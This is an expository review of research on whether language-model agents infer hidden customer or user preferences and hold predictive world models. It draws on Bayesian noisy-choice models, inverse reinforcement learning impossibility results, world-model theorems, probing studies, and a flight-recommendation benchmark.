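# Whether language-model agents infer hidden preferences and build predictive world models

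## What it means to infer a preference and to model a world

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in an environment over many steps, using tools or code. Such agents increasingly have to make decisions without being told the most important facts, such as what other people want. Some do this well, but it is hard to tell whether they are inferring the hidden facts from evidence and reasoning from them, or following simple rules that happen to suit the conditions.

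Suppose an agent runs a subscription business that sells one plan at $30 a month. Every week it sees how many people signed up and how many cancelled, and it must decide whether to raise the price to $40. It would most help the agent to know each customer's *willingness to pay*, the highest price that person would pay rather than go without the plan. No record contains that number. It is a *latent preference*, something a person wants or will pay for that the agent must infer from what the person does or says. The records are also noisy. Some people cancel because they moved abroad, and some who think the price is too high forget to cancel.

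Computer scientists call this a *partially observable environment*. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard formulation. The environment has a hidden state, a set of actions, a set of observations, a transition rule that gives the probabilities of the next state after the agent acts, and a rule that links states and actions to what the agent sees. Here the hidden state includes what each customer thinks the plan is worth. Setting a price is an action, and the weekly counts are the observations. The transition rule describes how a price rise changes the customer base, including the people who stay but are now closer to leaving.

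A *world model* is a representation of how the environment changes, including how it responds to actions, that can be used to answer questions about it. Warrier and colleagues give the example of a cook in a familiar kitchen, who uses the same knowledge to judge from the steam how long a covered pot needs, notice that the knives have moved to another drawer, and plan a set of recipes. A world model of the subscription business could likewise be used both to forecast revenue at today's price and to answer a different kind of question, such as what would happen at a price nobody has tried.

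### From choices to preferences

Economists express preferences as *utility*, a number for how much an option is worth to the person choosing. For a subscriber the simplest measure is willingness to pay minus price: someone who values the plan at $45 gains 15 at the present price and would gain 5 at $40. If people always took the option with the higher utility, a single cancellation at $30 would prove that the customer valued the plan at less than $30. They don't, so most work on inferring preferences makes a *noisy-choice assumption*: people usually, but not always, pick what they prefer, and they do so more reliably when the difference is large. In its commonest form the probability of choosing option *i* is

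P(i) = exp(β·uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β·uⱼ)

where uᵢ is the option's utility and the sum runs over everything on offer. Psychologists know this as the Luce–Shepard rule, and machine-learning researchers as Boltzmann rationality. The parameter β sets the amount of noise. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains, choice is completely random at β = 0 and always optimal as β goes to infinity.

The rule predicts choices from preferences, but the agent needs to infer preferences from choices. It can do this with Bayes' rule. The agent starts with a *belief*, a probability for each possible value of the hidden quantity. It multiplies each probability by how likely the observed choice would have been if that value were the true one, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. This shifts probability toward the values that made the observed choice more likely.

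Suppose, as an invented example, that all customers are alike, that they value the plan at either $35 or $45 with even odds, and that β is 0.2 per dollar. At $30, a customer stays with probability 73 per cent if the true value is $35 and 95 per cent if it is $45. One cancellation raises the probability of the lower value from 50 to 85 per cent. One renewal raises the probability of the higher value only to 57 per cent, because renewals are common either way. The same rule can be applied to the untried price of $40. Expected revenue per customer would fall from about $22 to $11 if the value is $35, and rise from $28.60 to $29.20 if it is $45. The agent should therefore raise the price only if it is about 94 per cent sure of the higher value, which takes eleven renewals in a row starting from even odds. A program that does this arithmetic exactly is called a *Bayesian observer*, and researchers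 compare a model's answers with its results.

Inferring what someone prefers depends on the options they passed over as much as on the ones they took. *The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) applies Bayes' rule and noisy choice to an experiment in which three- and four-year-olds watched a squirrel puppet take five red discs from a box of toys. The children then chose, twice, the toy they thought the squirrel liked. They picked the disc an average of 0.96 times out of two when the box held only discs, and 1.67 times when only 18 per cent of the toys were discs. Only the alternatives differed between the two conditions. For the business, a sign-up to an expensive plan is therefore stronger evidence of a preference for that plan if a cheap one was also on offer.

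*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that the noisy-choice assumption, with a fixed β, treats every departure from the best choice as random noise, when many human errors are systematic. For example, customers who forget to cancel a plan all err toward keeping it. An agent that treats these errors as noise will overestimate how much the customers value the plan, and more similar data will only make it more confident in that estimate.

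### The rival explanation

An agent can run a business without inferring preferences or modeling the world. It can instead use a *heuristic*, a rule that maps familiar cues to a decision without representing what produces the outcome. In a market that changes slowly, a heuristic such as "repeat last week's best price" may earn as much as careful inference. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) found that a fixed set of rules beat every language model tested at running a simulated company with hidden customer preferences.

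Agents can also earn the same score while behaving very differently. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) describes a task with two options that gave rewards equally often. People, on average, split their choices evenly. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model, all well behind the current generation, favoured one option and rarely switched. Under the strictest sampling settings, they switched after a loss only 3 to 9 per cent of the time. They still collected about 25 rewards per hundred trials, the expected total for an unbiased learner, because favouring one of two equally good options doesn't lower the expected reward.

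The difference shows when the situation changes. Suppose the business now sells three plans, Basic, Standard and Premium, and has to withdraw Standard. The rule "repeat last week's best price" doesn't help, because last week's prices were for a different set of plans. An agent with beliefs about what customers value can predict where Standard's subscribers will go. Say 30 per cent of prospects used to choose Basic, 30 per cent Standard, 10 per cent Premium and 30 per cent nothing. Under the plain noisy-choice rule, the remaining options keep their relative proportions, so Basic should rise to 43 per cent, Premium to 14 per cent and buying nothing to 43 per cent.

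That prediction could easily be wrong. *LESS is More* (2020) discusses the rule's "duplicates problem", in which adding a copy of an existing option distorts the choice probabilities because the rule ignores how similar the options are. If Standard was mostly a slightly better Basic, more of its subscribers will move to Basic than the rule implies. So an agent that gives a wrong answer about the new menu may still have a model, but a bad one. A right answer is evidence against heuristics that depend on the old menu, but it doesn't rule out every heuristic. A rule of thumb such as "when a plan disappears, expect its customers to take the next cheapest" might also do quite well.

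Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, used the same approach in an experiment. Players try four buttons to find the one that usually shows red, and up to three of the buttons may be unavailable on each round. A player who presses a button out of habit looks the same as one who presses it because the evidence favours it, until that button becomes unavailable and the player has to choose among the rest. People chose the most probable available button more consistently than the reasoning models did, especially when the most probable button overall was unavailable.

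Good performance in familiar situations does not show whether an agent will cope with new ones. We can expect it to if the agent models people and its own prospects, but not if it relies on heuristics.

### Fitting, holding and using a model

Discussions often fail to distinguish three claims. An agent's behaviour *fits* a model if the model predicts what the agent does. The agent *holds* a model if something inside it contains the relevant information about the world. It *uses* the model if its decisions depend on that information.

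Fit is the easiest criterion to establish and the weakest. The economist Daniel McFadden, who developed the choice models now standard in transport planning, gives an example in Access Magazine. Before San Francisco's BART railway opened, his team used a survey of individual travellers to forecast that it would carry 6.3 per cent of work trips. The official forecast was about 15 per cent, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2 per cent. McFadden concedes that the team was partly "right for the wrong reasons", because it overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would still take the bus. Similarly, an agent whose prices match those of a Bayesian observer may be doing something quite unlike Bayesian inference. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, describe a program that predicts tic-tac-toe positions perfectly from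 a lookup table of move sequences. They argue that it seems unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game.

To show that a network holds a model, researchers look inside it with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read some quantity out of the network's internal activations. Li and colleagues turn this practice into a definition. Let W be the world (here, the customers), α the process that turns the world into data (the billing records), f₁ the network's computation up to some layer, and g a probe that reads that layer. The network contains a world model if, at least approximately,

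g(f₁(α(W))) = φ(W)

where φ(W) is a simplified description of the world, such as the customers' average willingness to pay. Feeding the records through the network and reading off the answer has to agree with inspecting the customers directly.

Without further conditions, the definition would be too easy to meet. For the network to have *learned* the model, an equally simple probe must not be able to read the quantity directly from the input. Last week's cancellation rate is already in the billing records, so finding it in the activations shows very little, but finding customers' willingness to pay would be more informative. The definition also covers only the state of the world and leaves the effects of actions for later work. A network could meet it by tracking how satisfied customers are today, even if it couldn't predict how a price rise would affect them.

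Showing that a network uses a representation requires an experiment. Li and colleagues cite a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When the researchers who found the neuron fixed its value at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at one, the network wrote positive text. Changing the representation changed the output in the way its meaning would suggest, which a probe alone could not have shown.

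An agent can also have information and fail to act on it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, navigate a grid maze with a key and a locked door, over 3,194 decisions. They estimated the model's beliefs about its situation from its activations, and the value it placed on each situation from its choices. The belief–action gap is how much less valuable the model's move was than the best available move, judged by those same beliefs and values. The gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. More precise beliefs do not explain this improvement, because the estimated beliefs were less precise after reasoning. In three cases that Okcu and colleagues single out, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and chose that direction anyway.

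Before any reasoning, one of their probes decoded with 100 per cent accuracy whether the model was carrying the key, but the prompt includes that fact, so by Li and colleagues' standard the result is weak evidence of anything learned. The steering attempts are more informative. Pushing the activations in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6 per cent of the time, the same rate as a random push. Adding one sentence that endorsed the runner-up move switched the choice every time the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7. The failed edits show that being able to decode information is not enough to control behaviour with it, though they don't prove that the model ignored the information, since a different edit might have worked.

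### Models in activations and models in code

A world model held in activations is *implicit*, meaning that nobody wrote it down and researchers have to infer that it exists. The standard case is Othello-GPT, a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) reviews the evidence that the network's activations encode the state of the board and that this information causally affects its predictions. Researchers had to work out what to look for, because the network's representation of a square is often more naturally "mine or theirs" than "black or white". Li and colleagues add that the network also relies on various brittle heuristics. A system can use both a world model and heuristics, so the question is partly how much it relies on each.

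A *code world model* is a program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. In the subscription business, it might be a script that takes the current customers and a proposed price and returns next month's customers. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) compares the forms a world model can take. Dynamics learned in a network's parameters can be very faithful but are hard to verify. Dynamics elicited from a language model by prompting adapt quickly but risk hallucination. Programs can be checked and reused, but each environment needs its own. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) describes a program's coherence as "a property you check, not one you infer". A script can be free of contradictions and still predict next month's customers incorrectly.

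Most agents fall somewhere between these forms. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, argue that an agent's knowledge of its world is usually scattered across prompts, model weights, stored notes, tools and the code that controls the agent, where it is hard to inspect and update. Writing that knowledge as a program makes it much easier to tell what the agent knows, but doesn't show whether the agent uses it. An agent can write a careful simulator of customer losses and then ignore it when setting the price. Its log will show whether it ran the simulator first, but testing whether the result affected the price requires changing the simulator's output and seeing if the price changes.

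## What theory lets us conclude from behaviour

An observer usually sees only what people and agents do. Theorists have asked how much of a person's preferences the observer can recover from their choices, and how much of an agent's world model from its success at reaching goals. The results are mostly discouraging for preferences and more positive for world models, though the world-model results depend on conditions that an agent running a business may not meet.

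### Why choices underdetermine preferences

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of working out what someone wants from what they do. The observer knows how the environment works and sees a *policy*, a rule that gives the person's action in every situation. The observer looks for a *reward function*, which scores how much the person wants each action in each situation. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. These always include the function that is zero everywhere, because any policy is optimal for someone who is indifferent to everything.

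Some of the ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change the person's order of preference. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, report from earlier work that observing the person in enough different environments can remove the remaining ambiguity if the person always acts optimally.

The subscription business shows how an extra observation helps. Suppose a customer cancels the $30 plan. The customer may have a low budget, and be happy with the plan but willing to pay only $25 a month for it and just $5 more for the better Premium plan. Or the customer may have a high quality standard, and think the present plan is worth only $25 but be willing to pay $60 for Premium. Under the noisy-choice rule, with β again at 0.2 per dollar, either customer loses $5 by staying and cancels with probability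 73 per cent. If the odds between the two explanations were even before the cancellation, they are still even after it. A thousand more cancellations from similar customers wouldn't change the odds, and neither would any experiment with the price of the existing plan, because both customers value that plan identically. At $20, either one would come back 73 per cent of the time.

Offering Premium at $50 distinguishes the two customers. The customer with the low budget has a 1.8 per cent chance of accepting, and the one with the high standard has an 88 per cent chance. If the two are equally likely at first, one acceptance raises the probability of a high standard to 98 per cent, and one refusal raises the probability of a low budget to 89 per cent. The distinction also matters for revenue, because the old plan at $20 brings in $14.60 on average from either customer, while Premium brings in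 about $44 from the one with the high standard and 90 cents from the one with the low budget.

What people say, like a second choice, can help show which preference explains their first choice. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone booking an expensive JetBlue flight. The booking could reflect a liking for the airline or for expensive flights, but asking for "the JetBlue flight" suggests a liking for the airline.

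### When the person may be irrational

The calculation above assumed the noisy-choice rule. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer can infer without assuming any particular link between what people want and what they do. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is a *planner*, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The observer has to recover both p and R from the resulting policy π = p(R) alone. Armstrong and Mindermann make the problem as easy as possible by letting the observer know the whole policy in advance, so more data could not help.

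Preferences still cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. For any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. This holds because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π. The customer who cancelled might want nothing and act by rote, might want at each moment to do whatever they are doing, or might want the opposite of what we suppose and choose the worst option every time.

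The noisy-choice formula shows why that last possibility is hard to exclude. Preferences enter it only through the product β·u, so reversing the signs of β and every utility leaves every predicted choice the same. A customer who hates the plan and reliably picks what they hate renews exactly as often as one who likes it. We rule this out by assuming that β is positive. This assumption is very reasonable, but billing records cannot confirm it.

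Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation makes things worse. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits has to generate the policy, so it cannot be much shorter than the policy's own shortest description. The absurd explanations add only a few lines to that description, so they are close to the minimum length. A realistic explanation needs much more, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and where it applies. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic account of a shopper would have to include details like that. The sign-reversed explanation is about the same length as the realistic one it reverses.

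Some parts of this argument are better established than others. The impossibility of a unique answer is a theorem. The claim that absurd explanations are short depends on the programming language, but it holds for any language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that realistic explanations are long, and they support this with examples.

Using an earlier result about corrupted rewards, Armstrong and Mindermann show that an observer who knows nothing about the planner cannot act safely on the person's behalf. For any policy the observer adopts, some reward function fits the evidence and makes that policy lose at least half as much as the worst possible policy could.

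Yet people infer each other's preferences all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which desires are likely and which behaviour counts as a mistake. Lin and colleagues' flight example depends on the assumption that people tend to mention what matters to them. A language model may have picked up similar assumptions from human writing, and the theorem doesn't prevent it from using them well. The theorem does limit how researchers can test the model's inferences. They can mark an inferred preference right or wrong if they built simulated customers and know the rule those customers choose by. With real customers, an agent and its examiner could agree because they share a false assumption.

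### Recovering a world model from success

Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a world model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) address the remaining case, recovering the world model from the policy and the goals.

Richens and colleagues assume an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The transition probabilities never change, the agent always sees the true state, and it can eventually get from any state to any other. The simplest goals are to reach some state now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals string these together, and the *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals the agent must achieve in order. A goal can also offer alternatives. Their example is a maintenance robot that must either carry out a series of repair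 steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

The agent doesn't have to be optimal, but it has to be competent across the board. For every goal of depth up to n, it must satisfy

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves it)

This is a *regret bound*, a limit on how far the agent falls short of the best possible result. With δ = 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as the best agent could. Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can compute an estimate P̂ from the policy alone, with an error of at most

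|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The observer gets this estimate by offering the agent bets. Suppose an email to a lapsed customer has a 30 per cent chance of bringing them back, and the agent knows this. The observer asks the agent to send ten emails and end up with either at most r returning customers or more than r. The agent must choose a side with its first action. At most two customers return with probability 38 per cent, and at most three with probability 65 per cent, so a good agent picks "more than r" when r is 0, 1 or 2, and changes sides at 3. The observer sees only where the agent changes sides, but can use this to place the probability between about 26 and 36 per cent. With a hundred emails, the range shrinks to about one percentage point. An imperfect agent may change sides slightly too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise.

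The formula permits less error as depth increases. For a probability of 30 per cent and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is 23 percentage points at depth 10, 7 points at depth 100 and 2 points at depth 1,000. Even an agent that does only a tenth as well as the best possible one must model the probability to within 7 points if it sustains that performance to a depth of about 890. For an event with a probability of 1 per cent, however, the maximum error at depth 100 and δ = 0.1 is 1.5 points, which is more than the probability itself. A competent agent may therefore have no information about an event that could ruin it, if the event is rare enough.

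Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. As the agents learned to handle deeper goals, this error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the goal depth. The method can therefore work well when the theorem's conditions are not met, at least in an environment this small.

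### Why short-sighted agents escape

The result doesn't hold for agents that optimise only for the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that the behaviour of even a perfect agent of this kind tells us nothing about the size of any transition probability. To get a customer back tomorrow, the agent needs to know only which email works best, and it will send that email whether it works 3 per cent of the time or 90. A ranking of emails doesn't help with the ten-email bet, because the right side depends on the probability itself.

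Conant and Ashby's 1970 "good regulator theorem" is famous for the claim that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem's notion of a model is so weak that a policy that takes the same action in every state could count as one.

Some foresight is useful in a subscription business, since a price rise that helps this month may lose customers over the next six. But an agent can make each weekly decision by ranking a few familiar options. If that produces good results over a year, we can't infer much about what the agent knows from its decisions.

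### When part of the world is hidden

Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent must know about variables it cannot see, such as customers' willingness to pay. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that receive only partial signals and to agents that randomise, as long as δ is below one half. An agent that decides every bet by coin toss achieves at least half the best possible success rate, but its choices reveal nothing, so this method of proof cannot cover a δ of one half or more.

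Cifuentes acknowledges that the extension's goals, oddly, still refer to the true state of the environment. In the subscription business, the agent would have to bet on how many customers privately value the plan above $40, and could win without finding out that it had. If the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, such as renewals and revenue, the result no longer holds. At the extreme, an agent that observes nothing useful can be optimal for such goals without knowing how the world works.

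Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves something weaker about goals of this observable kind. Different hidden dynamics can look the same on every test up to a given depth, so good performance doesn't single out the true ones. It does force the agent to remember whatever its predictions depend on. Suppose customers who have complained renew 25 per cent of the time and the others 75 per cent, and the agent has to bet on each renewal. If its memory treats the two histories alike, it bets the same way on both groups, and averaged over the two it is wrong half the time. In Nayebi's formula, the regret on a two-sided bet is

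regret = w · 4m / (1 + 2m)

where w is the probability of choosing the wrong side and m is how far the odds are from even. Here w averages 0.5 and m is 0.25, which gives an average regret of one third. An agent that does better must be keeping track of complaints in some form. It need not have any idea what the customers who complain want.

Nayebi's theorems also replace the requirement of competence at every goal with a much easier one, a limit on average regret. The recovered model covers only what the goals test. For fully observed environments, it covers the results of interventions, such as setting a given price. It doesn't in general cover counterfactuals, such as whether a particular customer who left at $40 would have stayed at $30.

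When a hidden difference does not affect which action is best, an agent can do well on any performance test without representing it. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) characterises the opposite case, in which the states that fit the same history have no best action in common, and measures the resulting loss. The customers with the low budget and those with the high standard are an example. With equal numbers of each, an agent that could tell them apart would earn about $29 per customer by making each the better offer, while an agent that could not would earn at most about $22, by offering everyone Premium. Better reasoning cannot recover the $7 difference without another observation, so an agent can reason perfectly and still earn much less than a perfectly informed one.

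### What follows for a particular language model

These theorems show that an agent would need a world model, in a certain sense, if it met a demanding condition. To conclude that a given language model has one, someone has to check that it meets the condition. The theorem by Richens and colleagues relies on how an agent's choices change from goal to goal, but a company simulation usually gives the agent a single goal, such as finishing with as much money as possible. A business also breaks some of the theorem's assumptions. Markets drift, and a bankrupt company cannot usually get back to where it was, whereas the theorem requires a route from every state to every other. *CASSANDRA* (Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on modelling simulated businesses, cites Richens and colleagues for the claim that planning far ahead requires an internal model. That may be true, but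 the theorem does not establish it for a business with hidden variables.

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that competence at every goal is also hard to achieve. It considers agents that choose by a fixed rule from the current state and the goal, and proves that if such an agent is less than optimal, then for any failure rate below 100% there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, at which the agent exceeds that rate. The paper therefore certifies an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, using goals whose difficulty depends on that transition alone. At depth 100 in the paper's test environment, this method guarantees an error below 0.67 percentage points, where the earlier bound allows 5.31. However, the examiner must already know the transition's true probability, or have a good estimate of it, to decide whether the agent passes.

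In a larger maze with 625 states, Lu and colleagues put a key and a door at certified transitions and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but often went round in circles when its task was to write on the paper. These agents are designed to plan with a learned map, so the experiment shows that the method can find the accurate parts of a map, but not whether an agent trained differently would have a map at all.

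Lu and colleagues also prove a negative result that resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's. If an agent does badly at a set of goals, an observer can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would be good, so the observer can't tell from the behaviour whether the agent has mistaken beliefs or plans badly with correct ones. A business agent that keeps raising prices while customers leave might believe they will come back, or it might know they won't and fail to plan for it.

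Even an agent that passes every test may not store its knowledge in a usable form. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. A huge table listing the right side of every bet would satisfy the theorem, much like the tic-tac-toe lookup table that Li and colleagues describe. An observer could work out from the bet table that emails succeed 30 per cent of the time, but the agent could not look that number up to answer a new kind of question. The method can also miss knowledge the agent has. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a good model but poor planning would fail the competence condition, and that a probe might find what their method overlooks.

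### Why a simple rule can beat a good model

Even if capable agents need world models, losing to a simple rule doesn't show that an agent lacks one. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) reviews cases in which ignoring information makes predictions more accurate, even when the information takes no effort to obtain.

Their main evidence comes from 20 data sets on questions such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. Researchers fitted each method on half of the data and tested it on the other half. Multiple regression weighted every cue by its estimated importance. *Tallying* counted the cues in favour of each option. *Take-the-best* went through the cues from the most to the least reliable and chose an option using the first one that distinguished them. Regression fitted the known data best, but both simpler methods predicted the new data better on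 average. Take-the-best was the most accurate on the new data, although it used only 2.4 cues per decision, compared with 7.7 for the others.

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain this through the *bias–variance dilemma*. The average squared error of an estimate has two avoidable parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a method's average answer is from the truth, and variance is how much its answer changes from one sample to another. A flexible model has little bias but high variance because it fits noise in the data, while a simple rule has more bias and little variance.

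Suppose the business has many groups of customers. It knows from years of records that 10 per cent of all customers cancel in a typical month, and that the true rates for the groups typically differ from that by 3 percentage points. The agent has one month's data on 20 customers in each group. If it estimates each group's rate from that group's data alone, its typical error is 6.7 points. If it ignores the data and assumes 10 per cent for every group, its typical error is only 3 points, even though the assumption is false for nearly every group. The two approaches are equally accurate at 100 customers per group. At 400, the typical error is about 1.5 points for the separate estimates and still 3 points for the 10 per cent assumption.

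A better model would beat both. With 20 customers per group, the best weighting is five-sixths on the overall rate and one-sixth on the group's own data, which gives a typical error of 2.7 points. To find that weighting, the agent has to know how noisy its data are and how much the groups really differ. If it gives the group's own data too much weight, it can do far worse than the rule. So the rule is hard to beat, and beating it on small samples may bring only a slight advantage.

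Gigerenzer and Brighton cite research finding that conditions favour tallying when the outcome is hard to predict, there are ten or fewer examples per cue, and the cues overlap in what they indicate. A new company with a few weeks of records and dozens of possible influences on sales fits that description well. *Homo heuristicus Outnumbered* (2011) disputes Gigerenzer and Brighton's claim that most people rely on such heuristics, but how often people use a rule doesn't determine how well it predicts.

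Lymperopoulos and colleagues' results suggest that the same trade-off affects planning. Their agents ran a simulated coffee shop for 50 days, using different models of how quantities such as satisfaction, customer numbers and sales depend on one another. In the coffee shop, adding links between these quantities helped only when the links were roughly right. Agents using a crude model that treated the quantities as independent finished with an average budget of 4,853, compared with 988 and 1,670 for models with badly chosen links and 9,951 for one with well-chosen links. Agents using the crude model still sometimes went bankrupt, and in a more complicated amusement park only 29 per cent of their runs lasted to day 50, against 47 per cent with arbitrary links and 95 per cent with the best model.

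Fixed rules beat every language model in CEO-BENCH, but that doesn't show that the language models knew nothing about what customers wanted. An agent can have a model of its customers and still lose because it reads too much into a few weeks of noisy data, or because it plans badly. It can also hold the right belief and fail to act on it, as Okcu and colleagues observed in their maze experiment.

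Winning would not have settled the question either. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe how a baseball fielder can catch a high ball by watching it and running so that the angle of gaze stays constant. The fielder ends up where the ball comes down, just as if they had calculated its path from its speed, spin and the wind. But the rule works only while the fielder is running, so it would not help someone who had to stand still and point to the landing spot. An agent could likewise make more money than every rival by using a pricing rule that happened to suit the market, without knowing what its customers value.

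## Choice tasks with a known correct Bayesian answer

Researchers who simulate customers and set the customers' choice rule can calculate the correct belief after every choice and compare a model's answers with it.

### The flight recommendation task

In one such task, a language model acts as a booking assistant. Lin and colleagues built the original version, in which people asked for flights in their own words. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) removed the requests, so the assistant can learn about the user only from their choices.

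A conversation lasts five rounds. In each round, the model recommends one of three flights, each described by its departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The simulated user then reveals which flight they prefer. After every round, Qiu and colleagues also test the model on 100 new sets of three flights without telling it the answers.

Each user has four hidden weights, one per feature. A weight of −1 is a strong preference for low values, such as short flights, and a weight of 1 is a strong preference for high values. The other possible weights are −0.5, 0 and 0.5. With every feature rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a flight is worth

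value = w₁·departure + w₂·duration + w₃·stops + w₄·price

and the user always takes the flight with the highest value. Leaving out the user who cares about nothing, this gives 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users. Eighty of them are half-strength copies of another user and make exactly the same choices. No evidence could separate these pairs, but an assistant that confuses them still recommends the right flights.

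These users are as likely to prefer long, expensive flights as short, cheap ones, so a fixed rule such as "recommend the cheapest" does little better than chance (33 per cent). The assistant has to learn each user's preferences to do well.

The Bayesian observer begins by giving all 624 candidate users equal probability. Simulated users never make mistakes, so the observer eliminates every candidate who would have chosen differently and rescales the probabilities of the rest. It then averages the remaining candidates' weights and recommends the flight with the highest value under that average.

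Suppose, as an invented example, that only two candidates are possible. A thrifty user has a weight of −1 on price and −0.5 on duration, a hurried user has −0.5 on price and −1 on duration, and neither cares about anything else. In the first round, one flight is both the cheapest and the shortest, and the user takes it. Either candidate would have done so, and the odds stay even. The second round offers these flights:

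| | Price | Duration | Value to thrifty user | Value to hurried user | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.65 | −1.00 | −0.825 |
| Flight 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.85 | −0.50 | −0.675 |
| Flight 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.95 | −1.00 | −0.975 |

The observer recommends Flight 2, which has the highest average value, but the user takes Flight 1. A hurried user would never do that, so the probability that the user is thrifty rises from 50 to 100 per cent. The recommendation was wrong, but it was sensible given the evidence at the time.

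If users sometimes made mistakes, the observer would need the noisy-choice rule. With β at 4, a thrifty user would take Flight 1 with probability 57 per cent and a hurried user with probability 11 per cent, so observing that choice would raise the probability that the user is thrifty only to 84 per cent. An all-or-nothing observer is correct when users never make mistakes, but a single mistaken choice can make it permanently rule out the user's true preferences.

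When it considers all 624 candidates, the observer predicts the user's choices among new flights with 58 per cent accuracy after one round and 81 per cent after five.

### What training on good guesses changed

Qiu and colleagues tested eight language models that had no special training. After five rounds, the models' accuracy ranged from 37 to 58 per cent. The best of them, Llama 3 70B, did only as well after five rounds as the observer did after one. Gemma 2 9B scored 37 per cent after both the first and fifth rounds, and extending the conversation to 30 rounds didn't help. Human participants, who played the assistant for 48 of the simulated users, improved from 39 to 47 per cent.

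Gemma's errors came partly from poor inference and partly from failing to use what it had inferred. Qiu and colleagues asked Gemma to rate the user's preferences on a scale from 1 to 5, then calculated which flights those ratings implied. Those flights were the right choice 48 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for Gemma's actual recommendations. When the researchers put the observer's conclusions about the user into the prompt, Gemma's recommendations were still right only 38 per cent of the time.

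Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* attributes the poor results to simple heuristics, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. This fits some of the evidence. Before seeing any choices, Gemini 1.5 Pro predicted that users would prefer cheap, short and early flights, while Gemma mostly predicted no preference, except for fewer stops. Both models did worse the further a user's tastes were from the model's initial predictions.

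Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models further on 6,240 conversations. In one version, the assistant always recommended the flight the user preferred, while in the other it made the observer's recommendations, including the wrong ones. The table gives percentage accuracy after five rounds for Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, in that order. The training did not include the hotel and shopping tasks.

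| Task | No extra training | Trained on true answers | Trained on observer's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37 / 38 / 37 | 61 / 62 / 53 | 76 / 75 / 68 |
| Hotels | 37 / 41 / 36 | 53 / 56 / 48 | 66 / 65 / 59 |
| Web shopping | 54 / 59 / 43 | 61 / 63 / 66 | 73 / 70 / 69 |

The two-candidate example suggests why a teacher who is often wrong does better than one who is always right. Before the second choice, the conversations with a thrifty user and a hurried user are identical. Training on true answers pushes the model toward Flight 1 in one and Flight 2 in the other. Over enough conversations, these contradictory answers would average out to the correct probabilities, but each one is noisy. The observer guesses Flight 2 in both conversations because its guess depends only on the evidence. A shortage of data may not fully explain the result, though, since Qiu and colleagues saw no significant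 improvement when they added more examples.

The errors in the observer's guesses don't by themselves explain the benefit of training on them. Gemma reached only 45 per cent accuracy when trained on true answers with 40 per cent replaced by random wrong ones, roughly the observer's error rate. The observer's prior mattered less. Training on its guesses brought Gemma to 66 per cent even when that prior was opposite to Gemma's.

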